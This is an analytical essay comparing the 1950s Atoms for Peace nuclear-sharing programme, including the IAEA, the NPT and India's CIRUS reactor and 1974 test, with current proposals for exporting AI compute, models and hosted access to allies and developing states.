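# Atoms for Peace as a template for sharing AI with allies and developing states

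## What was shared in the 1950s and what is being shared now

Through its Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries from the mid-1950s in exchange for promises to use it peacefully. The programme spread reactors, training and scientific knowledge, which some recipients later used in weapons work. The United States and China now promote the export of whole artificial intelligence (AI) systems, from chips to applications, and several writers have proposed Atoms for Peace as a model for sharing them.

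The programme takes its name from President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, as a special purpose, electricity for regions short of power. The speech said little about what recipients owed in return beyond peaceful use, and Eisenhower considered it an advantage that the plan could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection. Firmer terms came later, in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in agreements with individual countries and through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author describe the result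 as a grand bargain in which countries accepted oversight and limits on weapons development in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and expertise.

### Reactors, bombs and the material they share

Reactors and bombs both depend on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which releases energy and neutrons that split more atoms. *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that a reactor releases the energy slowly, while a bomb releases it all at once. Only a few materials can sustain such a chain reaction. The important ones are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and the processes that produce them for fuel can also produce them for weapons.

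Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot keep a chain reaction going. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and power reactors generally need 3 to 5 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). Specialists call uranium "highly enriched" at 20 per cent or more, and bomb designers prefer more than 80 per cent.

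Those percentages make fuel and bomb material look further apart than they are. Of every 140 atoms of natural uranium, about one is uranium-235. Removing 115 of the others leaves uranium enriched to 4 per cent, which is ordinary reactor fuel. Removing 20 more raises it to 20 per cent and leaves only four unwanted atoms. The actual work does not follow the atom count exactly, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort of reaching weapons grade. Elsewhere, in *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs*, the Center warns that the same enrichment technology can produce both fuel and bomb material.

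Some of the uranium-238 in reactor fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste until the used fuel is reprocessed. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in nitric acid and extracts the uranium and plutonium with solvents. IAEA inspectors use a benchmark called a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Used fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so roughly 800 kilograms of it contain one significant quantity. Plutonium from a power reactor in normal operation makes a less predictable bomb than plutonium bred for the purpose. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, identified no military programme that had relied on power-reactor plutonium, but concluded that it would work in a bomb.

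A research reactor is a small reactor that scientists run for its neutrons, which they use for experiments, training and making medical isotopes. Liou and Tang's *What are Research Reactors?* counts around 220 in operation in 54 countries, most with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, compared with 3,000 for a large power reactor. Small reactors can still pose a weapons risk. Most of these date from the 1960s and 1970s and needed highly enriched uranium, which is potential bomb material. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports 71 conversions to low-enriched fuel since 1978 and the removal of almost 3,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, close to 140 significant quantities by weight. When the fuel is enriched to below 20 per cent, the main worry is the plutonium that the reactor breeds.

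Some kinds of nuclear help therefore bring a recipient much closer to a weapon than others. A country that receives low-enriched fuel still needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant before it can make a bomb. Supplying either kind of plant removes that obstacle. Many commercial enrichment plants, if reconfigured, could make enough highly enriched uranium for hundreds of weapons a year, and even a pilot-scale reprocessing plant can separate enough plutonium for weapons. Low-enriched fuel is still a risk where the recipient already has an enrichment plant, because the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that such a country can more than double its capacity to make weapon-grade uranium by feeding in low-enriched instead of natural uranium.

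Export rules follow this ranking. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states formed in 1975, call for restraint in selling sensitive items and set extra conditions for enrichment and reprocessing plants. US law goes further and covers knowledge. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, "sensitive nuclear technology" includes unpublished information important to designing, building or running such plants. General training is harder to rank, because a physicist who learns to operate reactors abroad gets no bomb material or secret designs but does bring home skills that a weapons programme can use.

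### What an AI export contains

An AI service likewise depends on a series of inputs, which the industry calls the stack. The nearest thing to an official list is the five layers named in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the executive order that set up the US export programme.

The bottom layer is hardware: specialised chips, servers, storage and networks, along with the cloud services that rent them out. It supplies compute, the processing power needed to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it. The next layer is data, along with the systems that collect and prepare it and the labels that mark what each item shows. Training on this data produces the model, which is essentially a very large file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it through further training, known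 as fine-tuning. The security layer protects models and systems from theft and tampering. The top layer is applications that do particular jobs. Examples in the order include software engineering, education, healthcare, agriculture and transport.

The boundaries of the "AI stack" are loose, and Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* describes a great deal of confusion about the term inside and outside government. Compute and models matter most for a comparison with nuclear assistance, because a data center or the weights of a general-purpose model can be used for many purposes, and the supplier may not know which. A crop-planning application, by contrast, has little use beyond planning crops.

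### Three forms of sharing

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide the possibilities into sharing resources, access and profits. Sharing profits transfers money but no capability. The remaining options are hosted access, chips and data centres on the recipient's soil, and downloadable weights, and the supplier keeps a very different amount of control in each case.

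Hosted access gives away the least because the model stays on servers the supplier controls, and users in the recipient country send requests over the internet. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can still monitor and cap usage, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or discontinue the model. The US developer Anthropic, for instance, requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable model so it can study attempts to get round the safeguards.

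The supplier's government can use the same controls. On 12 June 2026, a US directive ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. The directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had treated remote access to a model as an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called novel. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the episode showed access to the most advanced models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

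Chips and data centres on the recipient's soil leave the supplier in a weaker position. The seller may not even know who ends up with the chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with an analyst at the Georgetown research centre CSET, reports that chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. NVIDIA, the leading designer, also opposes a remote off-switch, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that one would create a weak point that attackers could exploit. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where advanced chips are, but it was still under consideration in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

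How much control a supplier keeps depends largely on who runs the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, argues that a government with legal authority over a site does not necessarily control it, because the operating company also answers to its home state. An American cloud firm running a data centre abroad can keep records and enforce rules there. If a local owner buys the same chips outright, the supplier's main remaining leverage is refusing the next order. Nuclear suppliers had more leverage because a power reactor needs fresh fuel about every 18 to 24 months, while an installed chip needs only electricity and upkeep.

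Once somebody downloads a model's weights, the supplier loses every control that a host would have over that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that users download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and they have already produced thousands of models altered for that purpose.

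Open release does, however, reach the kind of recipient Eisenhower had in mind. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk exclusion from AI's benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds a political benefit, since open weights spread the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. Recipients still need the compute to run the models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers), far too many for an office computer, so a state that controls chips may keep some influence over how recipients use weights that another state's firm gave away.

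*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a mixed arrangement in which a licensed body in each participating state would receive the weights, adapt the model and offer hosted access to local users. The supplier would then depend on that body to act in good faith and protect the weights from theft.

### Two questions and the evidence on them

People draw on the nuclear precedent for different reasons. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, look to the IAEA's double task of promoting a technology and controlling it. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that states accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and share in the benefits of safe AI. The power to withhold chips would enforce the agreement. O'Keefe also warns that a recipient could break the agreement and keep the compute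 and the weights.

How likely that is depends partly on whether nuclear sharing spread weapons, and whether the answer carries over to a technology whose civil and military forms are hard to tell apart. Some recipients of nuclear help did go on to build weapons, but they might have done so without it, perhaps later or at greater cost. Hatz and her co-author observe that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. This could make a sharing bargain more dangerous, if it means that every substantial AI export resembles an enrichment plant more than a shipment of fuel. It could equally make the nuclear record less relevant, because nuclear controls were built around a few identifiable materials and plants.

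Speeches, laws and agreements show what governments offered and promised. They are much weaker evidence of what recipients did afterwards, as the gap between Eisenhower's speech and the later bargain suggests. Country histories can trace how a particular reactor or group of trained engineers became part of a weapons programme. But historians write most about the countries that built a bomb or came near it, so a reader can easily forget the many recipients that never tried. Statistical studies include those countries, but they have two limits. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civil nuclear help, so a correlation between help and weapons programmes does not show that the help caused them. And so few states have pursued weapons that a handful of disputed cases can change a result.

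A technical comparison can show what a plant, chip or model makes possible, but not what a government will choose to do with it. The Office of Technology Assessment cautioned that nontechnical considerations may dominate both the decision to seek nuclear weapons and the chances of success. For AI, the closest substitutes for a history are export records and smuggling prosecutions, which cover only the diversion that somebody detected. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but such figures are highly uncertain. If half of all smuggling stays hidden, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90 per cent does, it is ten times as much.

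The rest of the argument has to rely on analogy, because no AI sharing bargain has run long enough to leave a record comparable to the nuclear one. An analogy can be close in some respects and still fail in the one that matters. Even O'Keefe, who favours the nuclear analogy, concedes that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

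## How the nuclear bargain was made

### Secrecy under the 1946 Act

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the whole American programme secret and put it under a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the AEC's classification and licensing rules effectively banned exports of nuclear material and the release of sensitive data, including data on industrial uses. Washington also bought up uranium and thorium around the world.

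The Acheson-Lilienthal report, a State Department study from 1946, treated peaceful and military development of atomic energy as largely interchangeable. It concluded that no country could safely run atomic power on its own, because even a mainly peaceful programme might yield bomb material, and proposed an international authority to manage nuclear activity everywhere. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, took a stricter version to the United Nations that June, with sanctions for minor breaches and no veto over the punishment of major ones. The Soviet Union rejected inspections as a threat to its sovereignty and insisted that the United States give up its bombs first.

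The historian John Krige describes an early exception to secrecy in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*. From 1947 the AEC supplied foreign researchers with radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements used in medicine and biology. Recipients had to report on their work every six months, publish it if possible and admit qualified visiting scientists of any nationality. These conditions let American scientists see what foreign laboratories were doing. One commissioner, Lewis Strauss, thought the program too generous and successfully opposed a small shipment of radioactive phosphorus to Helsinki, in case it reached the Soviet Union. Six years later Strauss was chairman of the AEC and helping to plan the export of reactors.

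By late 1953, secrecy protected much less. The Soviet Union had tested a fission bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953. Britain, Canada and France had reactors too, and the British and Canadians were already supplying isotopes on easier terms than the United States. American officials expected Moscow to offer peaceful nuclear help and win a propaganda victory with it. In the United States, reactor technology was still a military secret at the end of 1952, so private firms could do little with it. Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the knowledge several nations now had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others".

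### The uranium bank

Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute part of their stockpiles to a common "bank". One aim listed in his speech was to begin reducing the destructive power of those stockpiles.

Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces the military logic of that aim to NSC 68, a 1950 US strategy paper. NSC 68 warned of a "critical date" in mid-1954, when the Soviet Union would have 200 fission bombs and could expect to land about half of them on American cities. Eliminating existing stocks of fissile material and limiting new production might postpone that date indefinitely, but only if both sides destroyed their large production plants. A bank would reduce the stocks somewhat but leave the plants in place.

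Equal deposits would also take a larger share of the smaller stockpile. If one side had 1,000 units of material and the other had 200, a deposit of 50 units each would take 5 per cent of the first stockpile and 25 per cent of the second. Krige quotes Eisenhower's aides proposing a contribution that the United States could manage but that would be "difficult for the Soviets to match".

Moscow saw little value in the proposed international bank of nuclear material. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), a declassified confidential draft, traces the talks that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles opened in January 1954. The Soviet government wanted to alternate between meetings on the bank and meetings on a ban on using nuclear weapons, and on 30 January Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov gave Dulles a draft of such a ban. Washington refused, because it regarded nuclear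 weapons as its strongest defence and thought that a mere written promise not to use them might tempt an aggressor. In August Dulles described the latest Soviet note as 99 per cent negative, according to a press report from the time, *Report On Talks With Soviet* (Papers Past). On 23 September he told the United Nations that the United States would go ahead with whichever countries were interested.

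The Soviet government dropped the ban as a precondition two months later and later helped draft the agency's statute, but the bank stayed empty. According to a 1956 report on the draft statute, held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the agency could act as an atomic pool if the main nuclear powers agreed on their contributions, but they never reached an agreement.

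Direct deals with individual countries needed no such agreement. They could start at once, while the agency would take years to set up, and they let Washington choose the recipients and take the credit.

### The 1954 Act and its agreements

Congress had already made these deals possible with the Atomic Energy Act, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August 1954. The act opened nuclear technology to private industry and allowed exports to countries that promised not to use them to make weapons. The timing suited the government because by 1954 it had enough uranium for its military needs, according to a short history of the AEC in a document collection kept by the advocacy group ICAAD.

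Section 123 of the Act required the United States to conclude an "agreement for cooperation", stating its scope and duration, before exporting reactors or fuel. The recipient had to guarantee not to use what it received for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and not to pass it on without authorisation. The president had to find that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security, and the text then went before a congressional committee for 30 days. Specialists still call such agreements "123 agreements".

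The guarantee covered only what the United States supplied. A recipient could sign it and still run a separate weapons programme with its own uranium and plants. The obligation could also be one-sided. Under its 1955 agreement, Canada promised to use American supplies peacefully, while the United States remained free to use Canadian supplies for military purposes.

Eisenhower set further conditions in a policy paper of March 1955. According to the Arms Control Association article, recipients would "ordinarily" send used fuel to American plants for reprocessing, keep accounts, accept inspection and eventually come under the new agency's safeguards. The return of used fuel mattered most because used fuel contains the plutonium a reactor produces. But American officials did not enforce these rules strictly, and other suppliers asked for less.

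Turkey signed the first research agreement in June 1955. According to Krige, a typical agreement gave the partner unclassified information on designing, building and running a reactor, and up to 6 kilograms of uranium at a time, enriched to 20 per cent. That amount contains 1.2 kilograms of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb. Also in June 1955, Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries. The AEC had negotiated two dozen research agreements by August 1955 and 39 by 1961.

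Exports later grew well beyond those first small fuel loads. The United States distributed more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under the programme and related schemes, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. By weight, that is about 1,000 times the IAEA's "significant quantity". The Soviet Union exported more than 11 tons through a similar programme.

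### Geneva, declassification and training

Technical knowledge spread faster than reactors. By February 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission had reviewed 25,000 technical reports for release. It fully declassified about a third and opened roughly another quarter to industry engineers with limited clearance.

Much of this material came out at the first International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy, which opened in Geneva on 8 August 1955. The IAEA counts 1,428 participants and 1,067 papers from 38 governments. The American delegation provided full engineering details of nuclear plants operating or under construction in the United States. It also brought a working research reactor, which 50,000 people came to see. Qualified visitors could operate it, because its builder wanted to show that a reactor could run safely "without elaborate preparations or complicated facilities".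 The AEC had expected to spend $300,000 to $400,000 on the reactor, according to National Security Council minutes in the ICAAD collection. Switzerland bought it afterwards for $180,000.

The United States also offered training alongside the conference. In September 1954, Dulles had announced a reactor school for foreign students and invited foreign doctors to work in American cancer hospitals that used atomic techniques. The AEC set up the school at Argonne, a national laboratory near Chicago. This training could not be taken back, unlike used fuel, which a section 123 agreement could require a country to return.

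Krige stresses that openness also served as surveillance, helping the United States find out what other countries could do. In 1950, a State Department panel had recommended that American scientists use international meetings to learn about foreign research, informally and without arousing suspicion. The panel included Isidor Rabi, the physicist who later did much to shape the Geneva conference. There, the Americans discovered that Soviet scientists were far more capable than they had assumed.

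### The agency

*The IAEA's Early History*, from the University of Vienna, calls the agency's statute a "remarkable act of cooperation" between Washington and Moscow. Eighty-two states attended the final conference, and 70 signed the statute on 26 October 1956 (*Atoms for Peace*, *Michigan Law Review*). The agency came into being on 29 July 1957, after 26 ratifications (*IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary*, World Nuclear News, 2017). Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance serves no military purpose.

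Many recipients distrusted the second task. Developing countries feared that safeguards would divide the world into atomic haves and have-nots, and some saw inspection as a way for the great powers to restrict access. The negotiators had trouble explaining how checks would work in practice. *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, notes that the IAEA hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection only in 1962. By then the United States had been signing research agreements for seven years and had to do any checking itself. The agency eventually took over much of that work. The political scientist Robert Strong concludes that it became in practice an inspectorate for bilateral nuclear deals rather than the bank Eisenhower had described.

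### What Washington wanted

The State Department's internal history acknowledges the propaganda value of the Atoms for Peace speech, crediting it with countering a successful Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons and winning the United States an unusual degree of goodwill. It also mentions a genuine humanitarian wish to share the benefits of atomic energy and the hope of drawing nuclear material away from weapons.

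Krige takes a harsher view of the propaganda motive, seeing it as an effort to distract from an enormous arms build-up. By one official count, the American stockpile grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. Krige also links the speech to the outcry over Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat. But the test took place in March 1954, nearly three months after the speech, so the outcry cannot explain why Eisenhower proposed the programme. It may help to explain why Washington pushed it so hard.

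Competition with Moscow comes up repeatedly in the papers of 1955. A National Security Council paper predicted that the Soviet Union would use atomic energy to win over uncommitted countries. According to the minutes on the Geneva reactor, Strauss estimated that the AEC could produce a nuclear-powered merchant ship as a stunt in about ninety days, but he preferred to spend two years building a proper propulsion unit. Eisenhower then said he hoped something of the kind could be done before the Afro-Asian Conference in Indonesia the following month.

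The United States seems to have chosen its partners for their alliances and raw materials. Turkey, Greece and Portugal belonged to NATO, while Belgium, Argentina and Brazil were major suppliers of uranium. Spain under Franco had recently signed a military agreement with the United States, and South Africa's gold mines were rich in uranium ore. Krige concludes that the American need for allies and uranium overrode any qualms about their governments.

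Any commercial benefits were further off. American utilities and manufacturers were reluctant to invest in nuclear power. Officials did not expect American reactors to produce competitive electricity for at least a decade, but they did not want foreign competitors to take the market in the meantime. At the trade fair in Geneva, 50 British companies exhibited, compared with 16 American ones.

Arms restraint was the weakest of the programme's aims. The speech had promised to begin reducing stockpiles, yet by May 1954 Washington was telling Moscow that the plan had never been meant to control atomic weapons. When the bank failed, the exports went ahead without it. Drogan (2011), in *Atoms for Peace, US foreign policy and the globalization of nuclear technology*, goes further and argues that the programme was never a disarmament measure, but served to quiet criticism of American weapons, help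 American business, support development abroad and bind allies old and new. That fits what the government did from 1954 onwards. It is less certain for December 1953, when some officials seem to have hoped that a bank would slow the Soviet build-up.

### What officials knew about the risk

On 27 April 1954, less than five months after the speech, Molotov handed Dulles a memorandum pointing out that reactors generating electricity on an industrial scale also produce weapon material as a by-product. Spreading peaceful atomic energy would therefore increase the world's supply of fissile material. The Soviet government had an interest in saying so because it was pressing for its proposed ban on nuclear weapons. But the physics was right, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report had made much the same point eight years earlier.

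In a reply that Dulles began on 1 May and the State Department completed on 9 July, the United States told Moscow that governments could devise ways to stop diversion from power reactors, and that some peaceful uses involved no weapon-grade material. In September the Soviet side asked to hear more about these methods, and in November Washington proposed that experts from both countries study the problem. Washington had assured Moscow that controls were possible before the joint study of them began, and between the assurance and the study the new Act had opened the way to exports.

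Experts met in Geneva in 1955. The National Security Archive's *Report for Atomic Energy Commission* lists some early ideas, such as limiting most power-reactor fuel to 5 per cent enrichment and adding radioactive tracers to sensitive material so that inspectors could follow it. American officials left still believing that control was possible "in the right circumstances".

Others were less hopeful. In September 1955 Rabi, who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, told the State Department that without effective international controls even a country like India would "go into the weapons business" once it was producing plutonium. (India tested a nuclear device in 1974.) A month later Harold Knapp, an AEC analyst, showed the State Department the first draft of a paper on controls. The National Security Archive's *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), a memorandum by the official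 who read the draft, summarises it. Knapp thought the chief danger was power reactors and plutonium separation, more than the material the United States gave away. Any reasonably industrialised country could by then learn from published literature how to build a separation plant for about half a million dollars, and the plant could extract some 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, or two and a half significant quantities. A reactor to produce that much would cost another $10 million to $15 million. Knapp considered a weapons capability "not remote" for countries such as the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina.

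These figures were rough and left out the work of building the bomb, which Knapp still planned to discuss with the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. But they showed a weakness in the bargain. Its firmest conditions applied to fuel and equipment, while Knapp's main concern was a skill that anyone could now learn from a library. Two months after Geneva, the AEC group Knapp was working for was also still deciding what controls to attach to power-reactor fuel.

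The officials who ran the programme knew that civil nuclear help could bring countries closer to a bomb. They went ahead because they trusted controls that did not yet exist, and because many of them expected recipients to get the technology anyway. The Arms Control Association article also faults them for paying too little attention to the security fears that might drive a recipient to want a bomb.

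The National Security Archive (2019) has published 2,301 documents on American nonproliferation policy from 1954 to 1968. They record what officials intended and foresaw, but officials also wrote to persuade one another and tended to stress motives their readers were likely to share. Later writers disagree about the programme's effects. Weiss (2003) states plainly in *Atoms for Peace* that the programme accelerated proliferation. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) agrees that it sped the spread of nuclear knowledge, but argues that secrecy could not have stopped that spread and that the programme made common rules possible. The American documents cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on what the recipients would have done without American help.

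### From offers to a treaty

Those common rules took their lasting form in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing in July 1968 and which entered into force in 1970. Under Atoms for Peace, a government made a promise about a particular reactor or load of fuel. Under the treaty, a state without nuclear weapons agrees not to acquire any (Article II) and accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme, whoever supplied it (Article III). Inspection became the agency's main business only then. Before the treaty, according to the Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace*, the IAEA had been primarily a scientific and technical body.

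Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that forgo nuclear weapons receive access to civilian nuclear technology in return. The article recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular regard for developing countries. The five recognised nuclear powers also undertook not to help anyone else acquire the bomb and, along with every other party, to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member could now claim the kind of help that the United States had offered to chosen partners, although no supplier has to sell a particular item to a particular customer.

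The Non-Proliferation Treaty has two gaps. Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so governments have argued ever since about whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes the plants that can make bomb material. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty does not require a state that leaves to return what it received as a member.

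## Countries that received nuclear help and what they did with it

India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied as development aid, with heavy water from the United States. Pakistan, Israel and South Africa also accepted American nuclear help and later built weapons, though the material in their bombs came from other sources. Dozens of other countries took similar help and never built a bomb.

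Popular accounts often blame Atoms for Peace for all four weapons programmes, partly because they don't distinguish American help from French, Canadian and stolen technology. Judging the programme's role in each country requires working out who supplied what, what the country promised in return, how much of it went into weapons work, and what the country would probably have done without it. The last of these always involves some guesswork.

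### India's reactors and the promises attached

India's nuclear programme is older than Atoms for Peace. Homi Bhabha, a Cambridge-trained physicist, founded a research institute in 1945 with money from the Tata industrial family, and in 1948 became head of the new Indian Atomic Energy Commission. According to *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022), India's nuclear leaders deliberately chose technologies that could serve both development and defence, and bought from many suppliers to keep their freedom of action.

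India's first reactor, Apsara, used a British design. In late 1954 Britain's atomic energy authority provided drawings, technical data and fuel containing six kilograms of enriched uranium. Indian engineers built the reactor in just over a year, according to India's Department of Atomic Energy, and it started up in August 1956. At one megawatt it could produce very little plutonium, but it gave the engineers practice.

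CIRUS mattered far more for weapons. Canada agreed in April 1956 to build this 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for Commonwealth countries. *Exporting Disaster*, a critical account of Canada's reactor sales, puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so it produced plutonium well and India did not have to depend on anyone for enriched fuel. The United States agreed in 1956 to supply the heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows the reactor's neutrons without absorbing many of them.

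India promised both suppliers that it would use their help peacefully, but neither promise mentioned explosives. The wording for the heavy water was "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

The arrangements for checking how India used the reactor were even weaker. The IAEA did not yet exist when Canada agreed to supply CIRUS, and the two governments settled the details only in February 1960, in a letter they both wanted to keep confidential. A Canadian diplomat showed it to an American official that April, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records its terms. India would keep its own records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel. According to the letter, nobody could distinguish this plutonium from plutonium produced by Indian fuel in the same reactor.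 By 1962 CIRUS ran entirely on Indian-made fuel, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India Nuclear Chronology* (2011), so Canada could not have requested a joint audit of any new plutonium.

An American told a Canadian that the terms Canada had accepted for India's reactor amounted to no safeguards at all. The Canadian, speaking off the record, largely agreed. Canada had been too committed to the project to insist on more. It feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone and load it with Indian fuel, and that Canada's reputation would suffer if the reactor failed.

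Washington had also made compromises. Bhabha objected to safeguards on principle, arguing that inspections would follow supplied material through every later use and would apply only to countries poor enough to need help. Sarkar shows that Strauss, the AEC's chairman, saw this objection as a serious obstacle. Yet in the hope of closer collaboration later, Strauss had already let the AEC provide India with 30 tons of heavy water for another reactor without the section 123 agreement that would have required safeguards.

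### The plant at Trombay

India needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium from CIRUS's used fuel. In 1959 Bhabha bought designs for one from Vitro International, an American company. Its parent had grown out of the wartime bomb project and had helped build the newest plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. The Indian and Hanford plants both used PUREX, a reprocessing method that the United States had declassified under Atoms for Peace. Construction began in March 1961, and the plant opened in 1964. Because Indian engineers had adapted the designs and built the plant themselves, no foreign government had the right to inspect it. Sarkar points out that the sale was legal and caused little alarm at the time.

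Bhabha had a civil reason for wanting plutonium. India has little uranium but a great deal of thorium, which cannot start a chain reaction by itself. In Bhabha's plan, natural-uranium reactors would produce plutonium, the plutonium would fuel reactors that turned thorium into uranium-233, and the uranium-233 would fuel a final generation of reactors. The plan was real, and other countries also expected to run reactors on plutonium. But India had separated plutonium by 1965, several years before it had a power reactor.

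Indian leaders understood the military possibilities. In January 1961 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru said India could make nuclear weapons within two or three years but would do so "absolutely under no circumstances". He may have been less categorical in private. Kenneth Nichols, an American engineer who had worked on the wartime bomb, recalled a 1960 conversation in which Bhabha said he could build a bomb in about a year and Nehru told him not to "until I tell you to". Nichols published this account in 1987, long after Nehru and Bhabha had died.

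Foreign governments saw the signs too. In May 1964, American analysts noticed that India was changing the reactor's fuel every six months, according to The Hindu. That is quick for research but ideal for a bomb, because plutonium-239 left longer in a reactor gradually turns into isotopes less suited to weapons. In 1968, Canadian inspectors found similarly light use of the fuel. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports that they told American diplomats India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. That is one and a half times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium.

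### The test and the word "peaceful"

India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Late that year Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri apparently allowed Bhabha to begin preparatory work on an explosive. In October 1965, American intelligence agencies suggested that India might present an underground test as peaceful, according to documents in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006).

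In October 1970 the State Department told India that a peaceful nuclear explosion was indistinguishable from a weapons test and would break their agreements. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning directly, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Post-Mortem on 1974 Indian Test Criticized Intelligence Community Performance* (2011). India did not accept this interpretation. On the day of India's 1974 test, Schneider wrote in a State Department cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), that Washington had "a problem" with India if the plutonium came from CIRUS, but found "no dissimulation" in Indian officials' earlier statements about their plans.

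India had an arguable case on the wording of the heavy-water agreement. The United States had spent years studying nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours in its Plowshare programme, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members the benefits of peaceful explosions. The treaty forbids members without nuclear weapons to build such devices themselves, but India had not signed it. The American warning of 1970 came 14 years after the heavy-water agreement, so India could treat the warning as one side's interpretation.

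The United States argued that a device that can move rock can also destroy a city, so a promise of peaceful use that allows one to be built gives the supplier almost no protection. India's later admissions also weakened its position. In 2006 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted a report by Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control specialist, as saying that India now acknowledged having tested a weapon design. India had at least violated the purpose of its promises, but the suppliers had left the wording open to interpretation. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have centered on disagreements over what counts as peaceful use.

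In August 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* recommended trying to find out whether India had used American heavy water to make the plutonium, but advised waiting until talks about Tarapur, an American-built power station in India, were over.

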